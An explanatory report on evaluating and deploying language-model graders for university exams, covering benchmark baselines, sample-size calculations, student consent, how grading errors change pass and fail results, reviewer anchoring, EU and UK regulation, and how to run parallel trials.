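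People can also overfit to a private test by using it too often. Suppose someone tries 50 prompts that all have a true error rate of 10%, on a test that is accurate to within 3 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will appear to have an error rate of about 6.6%. S-GRADES allows up to five single submissions a minute, a limit that doesn't prevent this. Course staff should experiment on the set-up questions and run the private test only on the grader they have chosen.

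The benchmark also has to specify the grader's version. A company can change the model behind a product name, so the record should include the dated version where one exists, such as Qwen-flash-2025-07-28 in JorGPT. It should also include the full prompt, the settings, the date and every raw output. If the provider withdraws that version, the course must run the test again with the new grader.

### Three simple graders for comparison

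A grader's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a much simpler method. Every benchmark result should therefore come with results for giving every answer the same mark, grading by answer length alone, and using a second examiner.

The constant mark is the easiest baseline to calculate and can be hard to beat. Meyer, Breuer and Fürst (2024), in *ASAG2024*, combined seven datasets with about 19,000 answers and converted all the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. In a longer account, *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2024), Breuer and Meyer report an RMSE of 0.31 for GPT-4o, the same as for giving every answer its dataset's average mark.

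The constant did so well because marks in most of the datasets were bunched near the top of the scale. To correct for this, the researchers divided the scale into ten equal ranges and gave the same total weight to each range that contained answers.

| Grader | RMSE, weighted by range |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.30 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 |
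| Average mark for every answer | 0.40 |
| Prometheus II, trained to score text | 0.43 |
| BART-SAF, trained to mark answers | 0.48 |

With the weights, GPT-4o is clearly better than the constant, while the two models trained for scoring are worse. The answers used to train BART-SAF most often got full marks, and on several other datasets it gave every answer full marks. A course should report the error both with and without weights, since the weighted error shows whether the grader can tell answers apart and the unweighted error shows how far off a typical student's mark would be.

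On the fourth RiceChem question, the trained model judged 60.6% of the criteria correctly. The precision and recall that Sonkar and colleagues report imply that students had met about 85% of the criteria, so a program that always answered "met" would have been more accurate than the model.

The length-only grader predicts an answer's mark from its word count relative to other answers to the same question. The teacher fits this relation on the set-up answers and applies it to the test. Longer answers often cover more of the required points, so this grader may agree moderately well with the examiners even though it ignores the answers' content. If its QWK is 0.45 and the language model's is 0.50, most of the model's apparent skill could come from length. The teacher can check this with the paired test on padded answers.

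The second examiner's marks show how much better a grader could reasonably be. In one of the seven datasets, on computer networks, two graduate students marked the answers. The human RMSE was 0.09, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4o. In this 2024 comparison, GPT-4o had a very short prompt with no marking criteria, so a current model with proper criteria might come much closer to the human figure. The second examiner should mark the same test answers as the model, using the same material, because a figure from another course or year could be far too high or too low.

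### How many answers and questions

Suppose the teacher expects the grader to give the wrong mark on about 10% of answers and wants to know the true rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the answers are independent, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E² = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 385

where p is the expected error rate and E is the margin.

But errors on the same question tend to go together, so the correction for clustered answers from the section on agreement applies here too. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two answers to the same question, and m is the number of answers per question, the teacher has to multiply the sample size by the design effect

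1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 answers per question and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the benchmark needs about 1,115 answers, spread over 56 questions.

| Answers per question | Design effect | Answers needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 538 | 108 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,115 | 56 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 4,188 | 42 |

Adding answers to the same questions soon stops helping. Even with unlimited answers per question, the teacher would need at least 39 questions to get a margin of error of 3 points for new questions. A ten-question exam with 100 students gives 1,000 answers, but its margin would be about 6 points.

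By the same formula, some large datasets provide little information about new questions. If the correlation is again 0.1, JorGPT's 3,041 answers provide about as much information as 436 independent ones. The 3,096 answers to ALICE's held-out questions are equivalent to about 207 independent answers, and RiceChem's 1,264 answers to four questions are equivalent to about 39.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the teacher should estimate it from a pilot. The benchmark needs 750 answers over 38 questions if the correlation is 0.05, and about 1,845 answers over 93 questions if it is 0.2. The calculation also assumes that each student contributes few answers. JorGPT has only 79 students, who wrote about 38 answers each, so errors that depend on a student's way of writing would further reduce the information its answers provide.

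Few courses have 56 suitable questions in one exam, but several years of exams might. Most of the work is marking. If an answer takes two minutes to mark, two examiners who each mark all 1,120 answers need about 75 hours in total. A course that doesn't have that much examiner time can build a smaller benchmark, as long as it reports the wider margin of error and limits its claim to the questions it tested.

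### Consent, privacy and publication

Students wrote their answers to pass a course, so using them in a benchmark needs a separate legal and ethical basis. For JorGPT, an ethics committee approved the project, the students gave informed consent, and the researchers replaced the students' identities with irreversible codes before publication. Consent should cover testing future models, sharing the answers with other researchers, and sending them to outside companies.

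Removing names may not be enough, since a student may mention an employer or an illness in an answer, so somebody has to read the answers before release. If the university uses irreversible codes, it can no longer find and delete the answers of a student who withdraws. For a private benchmark, it can keep the key linking codes to students in a separate, protected place. The university should also compare the marks of students who consented with those of the whole class, because weaker students may be less willing to take part.

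Publishing the whole benchmark would let other researchers repeat the test, look for marking errors and try better graders. It would also expose students' writing permanently and let companies train models on the benchmark. Keeping it all private avoids both problems, but outsiders would have to trust the university's figures.

The university can publish much of the evidence without the answers. It can release the syllabus, the prompt, the program that calculates the results, and a table with each answer's marks from the examiners and the model. Other researchers could then check every statistic, although they couldn't judge whether a particular mark was right. To let them judge marks, the university can publish a small sample of answers from students who agreed, or let visiting researchers read the rest on its own computers. Once it retires a test set, the university can release all the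 answers that the students' consent covers.

A server like the one for S-GRADES solves only part of the problem, because researchers still download the answers. The university can avoid releasing the answers to outside researchers by running their prompts itself. If it uses an open-weight model, the answers never leave the university's computers. A commercial model still sends them to the provider, so the university needs a contract covering how the provider stores the answers and whether it can train on them.

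### Whether one benchmark can serve many courses

A shared benchmark would spare each course most of this work and make graders easier to compare. It could identify models that fail almost everywhere, and it would help developers who have no access to students' answers. Public data are especially scarce for longer university work, but *Exposía* (2026) provides draft and final versions of research proposals, with feedback, from one course at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

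But a grader that does well on a shared benchmark may still not suit a particular course, as the two Saudi computing exams showed. Courses differ in their syllabus, how strictly they are graded and the kinds of answer they accept. A grader could also do well on average over many courses and still be useless for one of them.

Holding out courses would give the university some evidence about how a grader would perform on new ones, but the university would need to hold out many. If the grader met the required standard in all ten held-out courses, the university could be 95% confident only that it would do so in at least 74% of similar courses. Even that holds only if the ten are a random sample, and the courses that volunteer for a trial are probably the ones with the clearest criteria.

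Sharing the method makes more sense than sharing the answers. Courses could use the same file format, baselines, wording tests and calculations, each with its own syllabus, criteria and private answers. A new course could start with a grader that had done well in similar courses, test it on a smaller set of its own answers, and report the result separately from those of other courses.

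## Deciding whether the accuracy is good enough for a given use

A benchmark measures how far a grader's marks are from the examiners', but students care about whether they pass and which degree class they get. Before using a grader, course staff have to work out how many of these results would change, and for which students.

### From errors on questions to wrong results

Suppose an exam has ten questions worth ten marks each, and the model's error on each question has a standard deviation of 1 mark. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the error on the total has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 marks. If the model makes the same error on all ten of a student's answers, nothing cancels and the figure is 10 marks. For anything in between, where ρ is the correlation between the errors on two of a student's answers, it is

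√(10 + 90ρ)

A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 4.4 marks, and 0.3 raises it to 6.1.

In practice, a model's errors on different questions can almost all go in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out. With the strict prompt in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average error was 2.29 marks per question and 15.96 marks on the total for the seven questions, almost exactly seven times as large.

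To see how this affects results, suppose the examiners' totals average 55 with a standard deviation of 12, the pass mark is 40, and the model's errors are normally distributed with no bias. A result counts as wrong if it differs from the examiners'.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error on the total | 3.2 | 10 |
| Chance of failing with an examiners' total of 43 | 17% | 38% |
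| Chance of failing with an examiners' total of 50 | 0.1% | 16% |
| Students out of 1,000 who wrongly fail | 23 | 95 |
| Students out of 1,000 who wrongly pass | 16 | 32 |

The model grades too low as often as too high, but more students wrongly fail than wrongly pass because more students are just above the pass mark than just below it.

An examiner can prevent most of these wrong results by re-marking every script near the pass mark. If the errors are independent, re-marking the scripts within six marks of the pass mark, about 19% of the total, would catch nearly all of them. If the errors are fully shared, the examiner would have to re-mark every script within about 20 marks of the pass mark, which is 61% of the total and removes most of the saving.

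### Who bears the errors

A small bias can change how many students wrongly pass and how many wrongly fail while barely changing the total number of wrong results. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the model's totals on 20 exam papers correlated with the teacher's at 0.97 but were 0.68 marks too high on average on a 20-mark exam, equivalent to 3.4 marks out of 100. If the model in the example had this bias and independent errors, about 41 students in 1,000 would wrongly pass and 4 would wrongly fail.

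A student who is wrongly failed has to resit or loses a year. A wrong pass causes problems for later courses and employers, and in a subject like medicine it can harm patients. A course therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error. The same paper cites figures for the 2024 system that marked ETH Zurich's thermodynamics exam. About 95% of the students the system passed had really passed, but it passed only about half of the students who should have passed. Used alone, it would have failed the rest, but a university could have accepted its passes and had examiners mark everyone else.

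When a grade combines many pieces of work, independent errors partly cancel. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) compares marks averaged over four homework assignments for only ten students. It finds that, after a correction for the models' harshness, the students would generally have received the same letter grade.

Compression doesn't average out across essays, because it lowers a strong student's mark every time. Corsi and colleagues found a gap of about 12 marks for first-class psychology work. With a gap that size, a student who wrote first-class essays throughout could lose the first, while a weak student could gain marks on every essay. The University of Cambridge's summary of that research, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), warns of marking that "underestimates brilliance".

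Appeals will uncover only some of these errors. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), which covers about 850 exam papers, reports that a significant proportion of appeals led to a grade change. But students who wrongly pass have no reason to appeal, and students who trust the system may not notice that their mark is too low.

### What each use demands

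For practice feedback, accurate explanations matter more than accurate marks. The teacher in the Claude Code trial judged 92.8% of the model's explanations for lost marks to be accurate, so about one in 14 was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if students know about it and can ask the teacher. Accurate marks matter more when they count toward the course grade, even if only slightly. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) tested AI grading on quizzes worth about 10% of the course grade, and says midterms and finals would need much more cautious human checks.

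A model that checks examiners' marks has to find serious errors without raising too many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scripts contain a serious marking error, and the model flags 16 of them along with 5% of the others. An examiner then has to re-read 65 scripts to correct 16. If the model flagged 30% of the others, the examiner would have to re-read 310 scripts to correct the same 16.

A second marker can be less accurate than the first and still improve the result. If the examiner's error has a variance of 1 and the model's has a variance of v, and the two errors are independent, the average of their marks has an error variance of

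(1 + v) / 4

This is below 1 when v is below 3, so the average is more accurate than the examiner alone if the model's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.7, times the examiner's. The calculation assumes that the course has corrected any bias. Compression in the model's marks would still affect the average, and averaging the psychology marks would take about six marks off first-class work.

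Using a model as the only marker requires the strongest evidence. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) argues that the evidence required rises with the stakes and with the model's influence on the result. (This is a different Williamson from the one behind the testing industry's rules.) Besides agreement with human marks, the course needs evidence that the model's marks depend on the right features of the answers and are fair to different groups of students. Someone also has to remain responsible for the marks.

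### The mathematics tests in Brussels

Many universities would prefer to have the model propose a mark and an examiner approve it. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) tried this in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and reported the results in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*. Students took six ten-minute tests in class, each with two handwritten exercises. Together the tests could add at most one point to a final exam mark out of 20.

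Software scanned the sheets, cut out the answers and removed everything that identified the student. GPT-5.1 then marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a marking key. The system proposed the highest of the five marks, so that one harsh run would not lower a student's mark. An examiner then looked at the answer, the five marks and the model's reasons, and accepted or changed the proposal.

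The marking key needed more revision than any other part. An early version gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly", and the model gave credit for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. The researchers got more consistent marks from small steps worth two or three points each. They also had the system flag answers whose five marks varied widely, but they found no threshold that separated real errors from harmless variation, so an examiner had to check every answer.

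Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the model's proposals, in different orders. The proposals cut marking time by an average of 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 40.5%. Marking was faster with them in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions came from graders who used the proposals first. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of about 16%.

These times leave out scanning and the work on the marking key. If a course has 400 answers that take two minutes each to grade, a 23% saving is about three hours, which a teacher could easily spend revising a new key. The saving is more worthwhile if the course is large or the teacher can reuse the questions.

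When the graders worked without seeing the model's proposed marks, their marks typically differed from the model's by one point out of ten, about as much as from each other's. When they could see the proposals, the typical difference was smaller but the average difference was about the same. About 3% of the marks they gave with the proposals visible were further from the model's than the graders' marks ever were from each other's, so the graders evidently overruled some bad proposals. But Vanhoyweghen and colleagues think the typical difference may have shrunk because of anchoring, meaning that the graders moved towards a mark they had already seen. The agreement figures from this part of the trial therefore can't show how accurate the model was.

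### Reviewers who see the model's mark first

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested reviewers by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and the others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so teachers could easily work out the right mark.

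| Proposed mark | Average distance from the right mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the right mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh. The label had no detectable effect when the mark was too generous.

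The size of the errors that remained under either label mattered more than the label itself. Even with a checklist, teachers' marks were 1.4 to 1.9 points from the right mark on average. Every group saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from the proposal. Some teachers may have weighted the five parts differently. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a study design in the AEA RCT Registry, includes a group that sees no proposed mark, one that sees an AI mark, and one that sees an AI mark with reasons.

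Review in a real course could work better or worse than this. Examiners know their own course and may be more critical of a grader they have used for a while, but they also get tired and don't have a checklist of the right answers. Until there is better evidence, course staff should assume that a proposed mark influences the examiner. It is safest for the examiner to mark first and see the model's mark afterwards. This takes as long as ordinary marking, so it saves time only where the model replaces a second examiner.

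Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), an article on a British higher education site, describes the same conflict, quoting Ofqual's working paper as finding "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. The Brussels trial suggests that this is too strong for short mathematics answers, although its graders may have saved time only by thinking less about each answer.

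### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list AI "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as one of these uses. "Learning outcomes" here means what students have achieved, not the statements in a syllabus. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

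Those requirements don't apply to this group of uses until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use before December 2027 generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include public universities, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

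The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples that roughly match the four uses:

- **Sole or second marker:** a system that proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams is high-risk if they count towards a final evaluation. By this description the Brussels tests would qualify, although they were worth only one point and an examiner approved every mark.
- **Checking:** a tool that flags unusual patterns in marks that instructors have already given can be exempt, provided that a person investigates and the tool doesn't change any marks. A model that marks every script again and suggests a new mark goes further than this example, so a university shouldn't assume that it is exempt.
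- **Practice feedback:** several tools that give students feedback fall outside the category because nobody uses their output to decide grades. A learning assistant whose reports help the teacher decide grades falls inside it.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. Because these are a draft, the exact limits could still change.

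Ofqual's rules for school and vocational qualifications in England don't allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark. The rules don't cover degrees. Ofqual is more favourable to using AI for quality assurance, which Williamson calls a promising application.

For degrees, the main legal issue is academic judgement. The Higher Education Act 2004 excludes it from the remit of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. A student can complain to the OIA about an unfair procedure but cannot ask it to decide that an essay deserved a higher mark. Wonkhe quotes the OIA's definition, which limits academic judgement to matters where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential".

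The article argues that a university could lose this protection if no expert formed a view of the work, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact that the OIA can examine. In one case it describes, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-detection tool. That case doesn't settle what would happen if a university openly used a model to mark, and the argument is one commentator's interpretation. Even so, a university that marks with a model should record what the examiner read, what mark they gave before seeing the model's, and why they changed it if they did.

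### Speed, consistency and trust

Speed is one argument for marking with a language model. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a teacher who reads fifty 1,500-word essays and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. In the Claude Code trial, the system marked sixty handwritten exams in about 45 minutes. Faster marking also makes new kinds of teaching possible, such as weekly tests, which few teachers could mark by hand and return in time to help students with the next topic.

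Models can also be more consistent than people. They don't mark more harshly on the last day, and in the Claude Code trial the totals from two sessions a week apart had an ICC of 0.96. But a consistent model repeats its mistakes across the whole year group, while an examiner's misreading affects only the scripts that examiner marks.

Accountability is harder to provide. A student who asks why an answer lost marks deserves an explanation from someone who can reconsider the decision. A model can write a justification, but Williamson notes that even experts can't easily explain why such a model gives a particular output. Human explanations have a similar weakness. Bloxham and colleagues found that lecturers often used the criteria to justify a mark they had already chosen, but a lecturer can still answer for the mark and correct it.

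Students' trust is a separate concern from accuracy. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI grading. In the Claude Code trial, 13 of 76 students refused to have their exam marked by the model. In the computer science trial with appeals, students found the feedback useful but remained sceptical about AI grading. A university can address some of this distrust by publishing its test results and offering a human re-mark, but some students object because they came to be taught by an expert. Copeland argues that they lose part of that if the teacher hardly reads their work. Teachers who stop marking may also lose the skill they need to check the model.

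Grading by a model helps most where students would otherwise get no feedback, such as on weekly practice in a large class, and least where it would replace a specialist's careful reading.

### Running a trial

A course that still wants to use a model for grading should first run it alongside its examiners. The examiners mark a real exam as usual, the model marks the same scripts, and only the examiners' marks count. The examiners don't see the model's marks until they have finished, and the university tells students how it is using their answers.

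Course staff should fix the acceptance limits before they see any results. For the ten-question exam, they might require that:

- the model differs from an examiner by at most 0.3 marks more than two examiners differ from each other, using the upper end of the 95% interval;
- its bias on the total is less than one mark, overall and near the pass mark;
- after an examiner has re-marked the scripts near the pass mark, fewer than 2% of students have a different pass or fail result;
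- no fluent but wrong answer in the wording test gets full marks.

The numbers are only examples, and a model used as the sole marker should meet stricter ones than a model used as a checker. Using the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate can change the result. On the computer vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with the neutral prompt was 0.19 points further from the examiners than they were from each other, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.41. It would fail a limit of 0.3, although its best estimate is within the limit. With the lenient prompt, the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.21, so it would pass.

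Testing the third limit also requires enough students. If nobody's result changes among 149 students, the course staff can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed results is below 2%. A seminar of 20 students is too small to show this in a single year, so a small course would have to combine several years of results or keep using an examiner for every script.

If the grader meets the limits, the next step is a pilot on work that counts for little, with an examiner able to change any mark. During the pilot and afterwards, an examiner should mark a random sample of scripts without seeing the model's marks, in addition to the scripts the system flags. The course should record how often the examiner disagrees, how long the review takes and how many appeals succeed. If reviewers almost never change a mark but the blind sample shows frequent disagreements, the review isn't working.

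The staff should repeat the parallel test whenever the model, the prompt, the criteria or the course changes, even slightly. On the machine learning exam that Habibullah and colleagues used, an instruction to be lenient raised Gemini Flash-Lite's average error from 7.5 points with the neutral prompt to 17.9, out of about 65. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of marked answers before each exam will catch a failure of that size within minutes. The staff also have to name someone who can stop the grader, and keep enough examiners available to mark the scripts on time if that happens.
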